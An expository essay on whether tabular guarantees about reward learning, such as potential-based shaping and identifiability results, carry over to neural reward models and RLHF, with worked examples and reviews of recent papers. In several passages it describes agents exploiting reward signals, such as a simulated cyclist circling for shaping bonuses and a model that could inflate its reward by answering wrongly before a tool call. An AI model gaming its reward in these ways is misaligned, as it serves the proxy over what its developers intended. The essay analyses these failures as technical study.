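# Do formal guarantees from tabular settings transfer to learning rewards in large neural models?

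## Finite decision processes, learned rewards and what a guarantee assumes

Reward learning infers a numerical goal for an artificial agent from human behaviour or judgement, instead of relying on a goal written by hand. Developers of language models use it to train chatbots towards answers that people prefer. Theorems about reward learning describe which rewards can be distinguished using a given kind of data, and which differences between rewards leave the agent's best course of action unchanged. The best-known theorems concern small, idealised problems in which a table could hold a separate number for every situation. The systems in use are large neural networks, and it is not obvious how much of the theory applies to them.

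*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) proves that unlimited noisy comparisons between complete courses of behaviour determine the reward closely enough to identify the best policy, or rule for choosing actions. Language-model developers also collect comparisons. They use them to fit a reward model, a neural network that scores responses, and usually judge it by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the response that people preferred gets the higher score. The proof does not guarantee that two reward models of equal accuracy will train equally good policies.

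*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained the same language model twice under the same settings, each time with a different reward model. The two reward models had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks (74.1 and 74.7 per cent on one, 87.9 and 88.5 on another, 65.2 and 65.1 on the last). The training reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving in tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, while the other collapsed. Both reward models were generative, meaning that they write out a rationale before naming the better response, so they only loosely match the theorem's setting, in which each response gets one score.

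Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found a milder version of the same effect with ordinary scoring models. They trained ten models by flipping different fractions of the training labels, then used each in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect copies of it. Accuracy predicted the quality of the resulting policy, with a rank correlation of 0.75 under best-of-n sampling (draw n responses and keep the one with the highest score) and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. But reward models of similar accuracy still led to policies of quite different quality.

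These results don't refute the theorem, because it assumes exact knowledge of how often people would prefer each trajectory to each other one, whereas accuracy records only which of two responses scores higher, on a finite set of pairs. The choice of pairs matters too. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), an experiment with 17 reward models found that accuracy on one benchmark explained less than a tenth of the variation in policy quality, while accuracy on another explained more than six tenths. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a technical report on training reasoning models, also argues that because scores on the popular RewardBench test are typically above 90, small gains there matter less than how easily a policy can exploit a particular reward model's errors.

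### Markov decision processes

The theorems take place in a Markov decision process, or MDP, a model of sequential choice. In the version that Skalse and colleagues use, an MDP consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, the probability of each next state s' after action a in state s, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R(s, a, s') and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, and the return of a trajectory is its discounted sum of rewards:

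G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The value V(s) of a state is the expected return from that state onwards. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The Bellman equation relates the two: Q(s, a) is the expectation of R(s, a, s') + γV(s'), the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. J(π) is the expected return of policy π from the starting distribution, and an optimal policy maximises it. The regret of a policy π is max J − J(π), measured with the true reward.

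In a simple example, an agent starts by choosing whether to collect a reward of 1 and stop, or wait one step and collect 2. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the Q-values are 1 and 1.8, so the optimal policy waits. A policy that always takes the early reward has a regret of 0.8.

Many results concern agents that are noisy but not random. A Boltzmann-rational policy takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), where Q is the Q-function of the optimal policy and the temperature α sets the amount of noise. The soft-optimal policy, also known as the maximum causal entropy policy, maximises the expected return plus a bonus, weighted by α, for keeping its choices random. It has the same exponential form, but its Q-function takes its own later randomness into account, through a "soft" value in place of the ordinary one:

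V(s) = α log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/α)

In the example, there are no choices to make after the first step, so the two noisy policies are identical. At α = 1, both wait with probability 0.69, which gives an expected return of about 1.55 and a regret of about 0.25.

### Learning a reward from demonstrations or comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning uses demonstrations to infer a reward that would explain the observed policy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds a policy for a given reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gives algorithms for three cases: a table of rewards over finitely many states, a linear approximation to the reward over a possibly infinite state space, and a policy known only through a finite set of trajectories. Reward learning had therefore moved from tables to function approximation (representing a reward, value or policy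 by a function with shared parameters) by 2000, although the functions were then linear.

Inferring a reward from demonstrations requires an assumption about how the demonstrator's behaviour depends on the reward, such as that the demonstrator is optimal, Boltzmann-rational or soft-optimal. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) described the soft-optimal assumption as the most popular at the time.

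The other source of data is comparisons. A person sees two trajectories, or two responses y₁ and y₂ to a prompt x, and picks the better one. The usual assumption about that choice is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(y₂ preferred to y₁) = σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

A large difference in reward makes the preference nearly certain, and equal rewards make both choices equally likely. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

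For trajectories, the return replaces r. In the example above, the two returns differ by 0.8, so a Bradley-Terry judge picks waiting 69 per cent of the time, and anyone who knew that exact frequency could calculate the 0.8 from it. A judge who never made mistakes would reveal only that waiting is better. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues uses the information that the pattern of errors gives about the size of differences. They note that many other kinds of noise would not provide this information.

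Because the formula uses only differences between scores, adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change any prediction. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) removes this ambiguity with a small penalty that pulls the scores towards zero.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, turns comparisons into a trained language model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, sets out the standard procedure in three stages:

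1. Developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on examples of good responses. The result usually serves as the reference policy, π₀.
2. This model generates several responses to each prompt, people rank or compare them, and the developers fit a reward model r to the comparisons.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to score well on the reward model without moving too far from the reference policy.

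The quantity to maximise in the last stage is the KL-regularised objective:

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference policy's, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. If the policy can represent any distribution, the optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β). This is a soft-optimal policy that starts from the reference model's distribution instead of a uniform one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same formula to fit a policy to comparisons without a separate reward model.

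Regret usually compares a policy with the best possible one, which is unfair to a policy that must stay close to π₀. Wen and colleagues instead define it relative to the best policy within the same KL distance of π₀, and divide by the gap between the best and worst policies within that distance. This cannot be computed for a real language model, so their experiments measure the improvement in true reward from training on the imperfect reward model, as a fraction of the improvement from training on the true one.

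The procedure is also more complicated in practice. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that made the method standard, used about 10,000 examples in the first stage, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. As of 2026, leading models go through many rounds of training, and developers revise reward models and preference data along the way, so a theorem about one data source and one optimisation describes at most a single round.

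### Text generation as a decision process

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *From r to Q\** (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a token-level MDP. The state is the prompt and all the text so far, an action is the next token, and the transition deterministically appends that token to the text. The episode ends when the model emits an end-of-text token.

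Every token could have its own reward, and the Bradley-Terry model would compare the sums over two responses. In practice, the reward model scores the whole response and the policy receives that score at the last token, while the KL penalty applies at every token. Implementations usually omit discounting (γ = 1), which is harmless because episodes end. Lambert prefers the simpler description of one prompt, one action (the entire response) and one reward, with no transitions. Rafailov and colleagues point out that standard RLHF mixes the two approaches, since it learns the reward for whole responses but estimates values and optimises token by token.

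This MDP is finite if responses have a maximum length, which is standard practice. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define the set of possible outputs as all token sequences of length L, with padding for shorter ones. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses to a single prompt. A theorem that requires only a finite state space therefore applies to language models unchanged. But no one can store a table of that size, or gather data on more than a vanishingly small fraction of its entries. A network has to estimate the rest, and each adjustment that improves its score for one response also changes its scores for others.

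### What the theorems assume

Seven assumptions recur in tabular results, though few theorems need all of them.

- Every state, or state and action, has its own freely adjustable entry. Razin and colleagues make the assumption explicit in some of their proofs, where a "tabular policy" has one trainable number for each possible output to each prompt.
- Data are unlimited. Skalse and colleagues assume that the learner sees each pair of trajectories often enough to know the exact probability of each preference. Eisenstein and colleagues, by contrast, trained the reward models for their dialogue task on half of a set of 44,000 examples.
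- The data visit every state that matters, a condition known as coverage. Unlimited data about the wrong responses would not help. One reward model in the experiments of Razin and colleagues, which had seen no responses from the policy it was to train, ranked 76 per cent of benchmark pairs correctly but only 59 per cent of pairs drawn from that policy.
- The learner knows how human choices depend on the reward. Skalse and colleagues concede that people are rarely optimal or Boltzmann-rational, so that real algorithms often rest on a false model of the person.
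- The person judging sees everything relevant. *Challenges with Partial Observability of Human Evaluators in Reward Learning* (2024) treats the case in which people see only partial observations and must guess the rest. Even a correct model of their beliefs then resolves the ambiguity in some examples and leaves it in others.
- The dynamics stay fixed between learning and use. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) contains a theorem that even unlimited feedback in one MDP can leave open aspects of the reward that matter in another.
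- Optimisation is exact. Knowing a reward with the right optimal policy is of limited use if training stops somewhere else, and Skalse and colleagues note that practical algorithms often come with no guarantee of finding the optimum.

More comparisons bring a data set closer to the unlimited data the guarantees assume, and longer training may bring a policy closer to the assumed optimum. But if the model of the person is wrong, more data only make the learner more confident in the wrong reward.

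### Three verdicts on a guarantee

When a neural network replaces the table, a guarantee may still hold, hold but become nearly vacuous, or fail. Razin and colleagues' work contains an example of each.

A tabular guarantee transfers if its conclusion still follows for neural reward models and policies, either because the proof doesn't depend on the table or because a condition that real systems meet can replace it. Razin and colleagues proved that if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses a policy is likely to produce, training by policy gradient (repeated small steps in the direction that raises expected reward) will be slow. The proof covers any policy that generates text token by token from a differentiable function, including neural networks.

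A guarantee can be true but almost uninformative if its conditions are out of reach or its conclusion is too weak to rule anything out. For example, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best possible one for best-of-n sampling, whatever the size of the network, but the reward models that Lai and colleagues tested were right on between 60 and 93 per cent of pairs, depending on the model and the benchmark.

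A guarantee's conclusion can be false when one of its assumptions doesn't hold. With exact optimisation and no KL penalty, a perfectly accurate reward model yields an optimal policy, because it gives the best response to each prompt the highest score. Razin and colleagues dropped the assumption of exact optimisation and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model for six passes through the prompts. When they used a reward model that ranked every pair correctly but gave scores that were close together, the true reward rose more slowly than it did with reward models that ranked only 59 to 66 per cent of the policy's own responses correctly.

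## Reward changes that leave the best policy unchanged

Two reward functions can give different numbers to the same behaviour and still have the same optimal policy, as when one is a positive multiple of the other. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards for intermediate progress so that an agent learns faster. They found a much larger family of changes that preserve the optimal policy, and showed that any other added reward can produce a suboptimal policy unless one knows more about the environment.

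Shaping can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the 1999 paper, describes how Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point. Klassen reduces the problem to a chain of states in which every move has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. With a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal, a step forward and a step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1, so without discounting the agent can collect an unlimited return by repeating them and never reach the goal. If each step back also has a penalty of 3, the two steps together earn −2, the same as without the bonus.

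### The theorem and its proof

This repair works in general. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add the following term to the reward for each move from s to s':

F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

By the theorem, the shaped reward R + F has the same optimal policies as R, whatever the potential. Conversely, if F does not have this potential-based form, then for some transition probabilities and some reward R, no optimal policy for R + F is optimal for R.

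To prove the first half, add up the discounted shaping terms along a trajectory. The first two steps contribute

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

Each further step cancels what the previous one left over, so after n steps the total is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the episode ends in a state with zero potential, or continues forever with γ below 1 and a bounded Φ, only −Φ(s₀) remains. Applying the same sum from any state s onwards gives, for every policy,

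Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

where Q' is the Q-function under the shaped reward. The subtracted term is the same for all actions in a state, so the best action stays the best. As Klassen points out, the identity holds for every policy and not just the optimal one, so near-optimal policies remain near-optimal. In fact their regret does not change at all. Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal policies don't change either, because they depend only on differences between the Q-values in a state.

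By the standard of the three verdicts above, the first half of the theorem transfers, because no step of this proof needs a table. The terms cancel within each trajectory, however many states there are and whether or not the agent can observe them fully. Shaping lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount, the average potential of the starting state, which no policy can influence. It therefore preserves the ranking of any set of policies, including the set a particular neural network can represent, even if that set doesn't contain an optimal policy. It also preserves the ranking under the KL-regularised objective, because it doesn't change the KL penalty. The potential can be a neural network too.

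The second half matters to a designer who does not know the environment. In the earlier example, going left from the starting state s0 gives a reward of 1 now, while going right through a state s1 gives a reward of 2 one step later, which is worth 1.8 at γ = 0.9. A bonus of 0.5 for going left is not potential shaping, but going right remains the better choice because 1.5 is less than 1.8. If the final reward were 1.5 instead of 2, going right would be worth 1.35, and the same bonus would make going left the better choice. A designer who knows the task can therefore make more changes safely. Skalse and colleagues extend the 1999 result by characterising every transformation that preserves the optimal policies in a given task.

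### When the terms do not cancel

The proof assumes that the shaping term uses the same discount factor as the return. Suppose a designer forgets the γ and adds Φ(s') − Φ(s), with a potential of zero at s0 and at the end of the episode. Going right then returns

Φ(s1) + 0.9(2 − Φ(s1)) = 1.8 + 0.1Φ(s1)

With Φ(s1) = −10 this is 0.8, and the optimal policy switches to left.

The potential at the end of an episode also has to be zero. If it is 10, and zero everywhere else, going left returns 1 + 9 = 10 and going right returns 0.9 × (2 + 9) = 9.9, so the agent does better by finishing early. If the process never ended, later shaping terms in the final state would cancel this bonus, but software stops counting rewards when an episode ends. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) sets the potential of all terminal states to zero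 for this reason, citing a 2017 result by Grześ.

The requirement that the final state have zero potential is easy to miss. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) uses a language model's scores of an agent's progress towards its current subgoal as a potential, and argues that no error in the scores can change the set of optimal policies. The paper checks this on a problem with three states, in which two moves forward earn a final reward of 1 (worth 0.9 at the start, after discounting) and staying put costs 0.1 each time. With a potential of 1 in every state, it reports a shaped value of 0.71. A terminal potential of zero would have given −0.1, so the final state must have kept its potential. The best policy did not change in that test. But with a potential of −3 in every state, each step would bring a bonus of 0.3, so staying put forever would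 be worth 2 and finishing only 1.47, and finishing would no longer be optimal. The language model's scores are never negative, but the paper's proposition is meant to cover any bounded potential.

Their algorithm has a second gap, which appears when the agent completes a subgoal g and moves on to g'. The shaping term for that step scores both the old state and the new state s' against g, but the term for the next step scores s' against g'. The two scores of s' don't cancel, so each switch adds γ[Φ(s', g) − Φ(s', g')] to the sum. A finished subgoal is likely to score near 1 and a new one much lower, so the agent receives a bonus at each switch. Scoring s' against g' in both terms would restore the cancellation.

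The potential can change over time if the value subtracted when the agent leaves a state is the same one used when it arrived. Müller and Kudenko rely on a result by Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in which the shaping term is γΦ(s', t') − Φ(s, t), where t and t' are the times at which the agent enters s and s'. If Φ(s1) rose from −5 to 5 while the agent was in s1, and the next reward used the new value, the rewards on the path to the right would be −4.5 and then −3. Its return would be −7.2, and going left would look better. Müller and Kudenko keep retraining their potential while the agent learns, and after each update they recompute the shaping rewards for all stored experience so that they all use the same potential.

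Even then, each update changes the correct Q-values, and a learner that estimates them has to catch up. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews twelve families of adaptive reward methods and describes the relationship between adaptation speed and learner stability as unresolved.

### The optimum and the learner

Suppose that all the conditions hold. The theorem still concerns only the optimum, and says nothing about whether a learner will find it. In the two-step example, let the potential be zero at s0 and at the end, and vary it at s1:

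| Φ(s1) | Reward for going right | Reward on leaving s1 | Return from going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 4.5 | −3 | 1.8 |
| −5 | −4.5 | 7 | 1.8 |

Going left always returns 1, so going right is optimal in every row. But a learner that looks only one step ahead compares the first reward for going right with 1, so it goes right when Φ(s1) is 5 and left when Φ(s1) is −5. Two shaped rewards that are equivalent under the theorem therefore produce opposite behaviour in this learner.

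The best potential for such a learner is the optimal value function, here 1.8 at s0 and 2 at s1. Going right then gives an immediate reward of 0 and going left gives −0.8, so the learner can tell from the first reward alone which action is better and by how much. Anyone who knew this function would already have solved the problem, so in practice designers approximate it. In a grid world where each attempted move succeeds 80 per cent of the time and every step gives a reward of −1, Klassen's slides use minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, a rough estimate of the total reward still to come.

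Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows that shaping has the same effect on Q-learning's updates as adding Φ to the initial Q-values. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that keeps a table of estimated Q-values. After each step, it moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards r + γ max Q(s', a'), the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Wiewiora compares two learners. One receives the shaping rewards, and the other does not but starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. In the second learner's update, the added potentials contribute γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the error, which equals the first learner's shaping reward. Given the same experience, the two tables therefore change by the same amounts and always differ by Φ(s). Because that difference is the same for all actions in a state, both learners choose actions with the same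 probabilities under the usual rules, whether they always take the action with the highest Q-value, sometimes explore at random, or follow a Boltzmann policy.

In a table, then, a potential amounts to an initial guess, and learning may never correct a bad one. For example, a learner might start with all its estimates at zero, always pick the action with the highest estimate, and completely replace the old estimate after each step. If it receives shaping rewards with Φ(s1) = −5 and happens to go right first, its estimate for going right becomes −4.5. In the next episode it goes left, earns 1, and never goes right again.

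Random exploration would eventually correct this, but it may take a very long time. Wiewiora notes that a learner whose initial values are too low may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to reach a goal even once, whereas optimistic values reduce this to polynomial time in deterministic environments. According to course slides from Brown University (2024), a terrible potential can slow learning and waste exploration, but the damage is limited because the optimal policy is unchanged. That is correct when training is unlimited, but with a fixed training budget, an exponential delay can keep the learner from finding that policy before training ends.

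Wiewiora's equivalence does not carry over directly to neural networks. A designer can add Φ(s) to one table entry without changing the others, but adding it to a network's initial output means changing the weights, which alters every later gradient. The network may also be unable to represent the sum. The equivalence still holds if Φ stays outside the network as a fixed term. A learner that estimates Q as the network's output plus Φ(s) computes the same errors, and so makes the same updates, as one that receives the shaping rewards. Wiewiora left the case of a restricted state representation to future research and suggested that shaping might be more useful there because the potential can be any function of the state.

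With function approximation, the class of functions must also be able to represent Q − Φ, which a table always can. Suppose a learner in the two-step example uses one parameter w for the value of leaving s1 and 0.9w for the value of going right, with a separate parameter for going left. Without shaping, w = 2 fits both values exactly. With Φ(s1) = 5, the correct values become −3 and 1.8, and no single w can produce both. The least-squares fit is w ≈ −0.76, which puts going right at about −0.69, so the learner goes left. With Φ(s1) = −5, the correct values are 7 and 1.8, the least-squares fit is w ≈ 4.76, and the learner still goes right. Of these two potentials, only Φ(s1) = 5 misleads this learner, whereas the one-step learner was helped by Φ(s1) = 5 and misled by Φ(s1) = −5.

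A smooth potential close to the true values can leave the network with less to learn. Algorithms that adjust the policy without estimating values avoid the problem of representing them, but shaping also changes how much their rewards vary, which affects training speed.

### Shaping in language-model and agent training

Shaping is attractive for language models because they usually receive a reward only at the last token. In the token-level MDP, a potential is a function of the prompt and the text so far. Without discounting, the shaping terms over a complete response sum to the negative of the prompt's potential, which is the same for every response to that prompt.

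Shaping therefore has no effect on an algorithm that only compares complete responses. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, divides by the standard deviation, and applies the resulting "advantage" to every token of the response. The subtraction removes any constant added to the whole group's rewards. Shaping matters only if the algorithm gives credit to individual steps. Several papers from 2026 use such algorithms and discuss how far the 1999 theorem still applies to them.

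Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, stay closest to the conditions of the standard guarantee. They train a network to predict how much text is still to come, on a scale from −1 (a great deal) to 0 (about to stop), and propose using the prediction as a potential. A direct penalty on length would change the objective, whereas shaping with the prediction would reward tokens that bring the end nearer without making the total shaping reward depend on the response's length. They set the potential at the end-of-text token to zero and require the same discount factor in the return and the shaping term. Because the prediction depends on the policy that writes the text, they warn that the guarantee "no longer applies directly" if the network is updated along with the policy, and they recommend freezing the network. Devlin and Kudenko's extension could cover a changing network,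 provided that each state's potential stays the same between entering the state and leaving it. The proposal remains untested, since Zhang and colleagues did no reinforcement learning with it.

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACO*, use shaping to train a model that answers questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge them. They interrupt the model before and after it uses the tool, make it give a short answer each time, and score each answer 1 if correct and −1 if wrong. The reward for using the tool is the second score minus the first. This has the form of potential shaping with γ = 1, where the potential of a state is the score of the answer the model would give there. However, they normalise these differences within each group, as in GRPO, and apply the result to whole trajectories. They therefore call the theorem a "soundness argument" for their method rather than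 a guarantee of invariance.

Two other features of the method prevent the cancellation. First, Feng and colleagues ignore negative differences in this part of the training signal, as Randløv and Alstrøm did with the bicycle, although the reward for the final answer still penalises a tool call that turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Second, no later term subtracts the potential after the second answer, so a model could raise its reward by answering wrongly before the tool call and correctly after it. This incentive is limited because the signal has a weight of 0.15, compared with 1 for the final answer.

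The same paper's experiments also provide the best evidence that the form is useful without the guarantee. In one variant, Feng and colleagues rewarded the sum of the two scores instead of the difference. A model can inflate the sum by writing its answer early, because both interruptions then pick it up and both scores rise. In the difference, these gains cancel. The variant's training reward rose fastest at first, then levelled off and ended below plain GRPO's. Its average accuracy on five benchmarks was 67.5 per cent, compared with 72.0 for the full method.

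Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, train models to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. They reward individual steps as well as complete proofs. Every step of a successful proof scores 1. In a failed proof, each step before the first error scores −0.05, and each step from the error onwards scores −0.1. The ideal potential would be the value function, which here is the probability that the model can still complete the partial proof. Kim and Yun cannot compute this, so they use the potential-based shaping theorem to guide the design and claim no guarantee of optimality.

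The paper also shows that one can write the step rewards of any given proof as differences of a potential by working backwards from its end, but this is possible for any sequence of rewards. A potential built this way depends on how the proof continues, whereas the theorem requires a function of the current state alone. The starting point would have a potential of −5 for a successful proof of five steps and −10 for one of ten steps, so the offset is no longer constant and the total reward favours longer proofs. The training algorithm avoids much of this problem because it credits each step only with its own reward, not with later ones.

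With 64 attempts per problem, the resulting model proved 59.2 per cent of the MiniF2F benchmark, compared with 57.9 per cent for a model trained only on whether the complete proof was correct. Both reached 19 per cent on ProofNet. A version that did add up later rewards scored 57.5 per cent on MiniF2F and 18.6 per cent on ProofNet. The gain from step rewards is small and doesn't depend on the policy-invariance theorem.

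Müller and Kudenko give a different reason for shaping, which is that it limits the harm from errors in the learned signal. They ask a small vision-language model which of two images is closer to a goal, fit a Bradley-Terry model to its answers, and use the resulting score as a potential. An earlier method, RL-VLM-F, used such a score directly as the reward, so its errors could change which policy is best. When the score is used as a potential, errors can slow learning but can't change which policy is best, so Müller and Kudenko consider cheap, less accurate labels acceptable. They also cap the potential at 0.9, just below the reward of 1 for reaching the goal, so that the last step always brings a positive reward. The theorem doesn't require this cap, which they added to help the agent learn.

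In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) abandon the potential form and have a language model write the code for shaping rewards. They state that these rewards carry no guarantee, because nothing enforces the discount correction and some include penalties for standing still. They add that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which trajectory is best, and that a bonus at every step can favour delaying the end of the episode. In a grid world where an agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal, the success rate still rose from 2.3 per cent without shaping to 97.6 per cent after the language model had revised its code in response to training diagnostics. In a simpler task, crossing a room with lava, the success rate was 64 per cent without shaping, 38 per cent with the first version of the code and 54 per cent with the revised one, with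 wide variation between runs. Because the added rewards lacked the potential form, the drop could mean either that they changed the optimal policy or that they only made it harder to learn.

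## What demonstrations and comparisons can reveal about a reward

Potential shaping changes a reward without changing the best policy. When a reward is learned from data, many rewards may likewise fit the data equally well, but some of the differences between them may matter. Assuming a finite MDP and unlimited data, Skalse and colleagues work out which rewards fit each kind of data and when the remaining ambiguity is harmless.

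We can treat a data source as a function from rewards to data. For an optimal demonstrator, the function maps each reward to a policy that is optimal for it. Two rewards are in the same equivalence class if the function returns the same data for both, in which case no amount of data from that source can distinguish them. A use of the reward, such as computing an optimal policy, is also a function of the reward. The data are sufficient for a use if any two rewards that produce the same data also produce the same result in that use.

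In the two-step example, where going right is worth 1.8, an observer who sees an optimal agent go right can't tell whether going left is worth 1 or 1.7. The observer can still find the optimal policy, which is the same in both cases, but not the regret of going left, which is 0.8 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

If the data cannot distinguish two rewards, nothing that a learner computes from the data alone can distinguish them. However, Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources leaves strictly less ambiguity than either source alone if each distinguishes some rewards that the other cannot.

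### Two further ways to change a reward

Besides potential shaping, the results involve two other changes to a reward. One is successor-state redistribution, which changes the rewards for the possible next states while keeping their expected value the same for each state and action. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. Rewards of 3 and 3, 6 and 0, or 103 and −97 all have an expected value of 3, so they are redistributions of each other. Transitions that cannot happen don't affect the expected value, so their rewards can take any value.

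A Q-function determines the reward up to redistribution and no further. Rearranging the Bellman equation gives

E[R(s, a, s')] = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s')]

The Q-function, the policy and the transition probabilities together determine only the reward's average over next states. Rewards that assign different values to individual next states but have the same average therefore have the same Q-function under that policy. If the reward depends only on the state and action, the Q-function determines it exactly.

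An optimality-preserving transformation is any change that leaves the set of optimal actions in every state as it was. Formally, a new reward R₂ qualifies if some function Ψ of the state satisfies

E[R₂(s, a, s') + γΨ(s')] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal under the old reward. Ψ is then the optimal value function for the new reward. In the two-step example, Ψ could be 1.8 at the start and 2 at s1, and the reward for going left could be any number below 1.8, including −100. Potential shaping and multiplication by a positive constant are special cases.

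The table lists what each source leaves undetermined about the reward, even with unlimited data, and whether a learner could still find optimal behaviour in the same environment.

| Data source | What remains undetermined | Enough for optimal behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | Any optimality-preserving transformation | Yes |
| Boltzmann-rational or soft-optimal policy | Potential shaping and redistribution | Yes |
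| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Rewards of impossible transitions | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state; rewards of unreachable transitions | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments or whole trajectories | At least the scale of the reward, and in some environments everything but the order of the rewards and which of them are zero | Not always |
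| Noiseless comparisons of gambles between trajectories | As for noisy comparisons of whole trajectories, plus the scale of the reward | Yes |

### Learning from behaviour

An optimal policy shows which actions are best in each state, but not by how much. To learn even which actions are best, the learner must assume that the expert takes each optimal action at least some of the time. Without that assumption, a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because every action is optimal under that reward. If the learner sees only the expert's trajectories, the only constraint on rewards in states the expert avoids is that they can't make those states worth visiting.

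Noisy experts give more away, because the frequency of an action depends on its value. For a soft-optimal policy with temperature α,

α log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

At α = 1, the agent in the example goes right with probability 0.69 and left with probability 0.31. The logarithms of these probabilities, −0.37 and −1.17, differ by 0.8, which is the true difference in value. The level V(s) remains unknown, because raising the Q-values of all actions in a state by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged.

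This is also why only shaping and redistribution remain undetermined. If two rewards have the same soft-optimal policy, their Q-functions can differ only by an amount B(s) that is the same for all actions. Substituting this into the Bellman equation shows that the expected rewards differ by B(s) − γE[B(s')], which is potential shaping with Φ = −B. Any further difference does not change the expected rewards, so it is redistribution. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for Boltzmann-rational policies. Under such a policy, the most frequent action must be the optimal one, and the log-probability of any other action relative to it measures how much worse that action is.

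Economists had reached a version of this result two decades earlier. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, explains that their "dynamic discrete choice" models assume a fully rational agent who receives a random payoff for each action, with the payoffs hidden from the analyst. If these payoffs follow a Gumbel distribution of the right scale, the agent's choice frequencies are exactly those of a soft-optimal policy. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with proving that two rewards with the same choice frequencies differ only by shaping, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) with the same result in reinforcement learning terms. These versions use rewards that depend only on state and action, so redistribution does not arise.

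Magnac and Thesmar also showed that the remaining ambiguity disappears if the analyst knows the reward of one action in each state. The choice frequencies and transition probabilities then determine all the other rewards. In a well-known model of when to replace a bus engine, the action with the known reward is replacement, whose cost is part of the model. If the analyst instead assumes these values for convenience, the recovered reward depends on that assumption. In the two-step example, setting the rewards for going left and for leaving s1 to their true values of 1 and 2 gives the correct immediate reward of 0 for going right. Setting both to zero gives 0.8 instead. Both recovered rewards predict the same behaviour in this environment, but only the correct one places the reward at the end.

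The simplest reward in the class is the logarithm of the policy itself. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for all the rewards that explain a soft-optimal policy over a finite number of steps. With the temperature set to 1 and the time index left out, it is

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')]

A learner can choose any function V that is zero at the end, and the formula gives the only reward for which V is the soft value function. Setting V to zero everywhere leaves r = log π. In the example, this reward is −1.17 for going left, −0.37 for going right and 0 for leaving s1, where the agent has only one option. It equals the true reward after shaping with the true soft value function as the potential, so the immediate reward now contains all the information about the future. The ideal potential for a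 short-sighted learner in the previous section had much the same effect.

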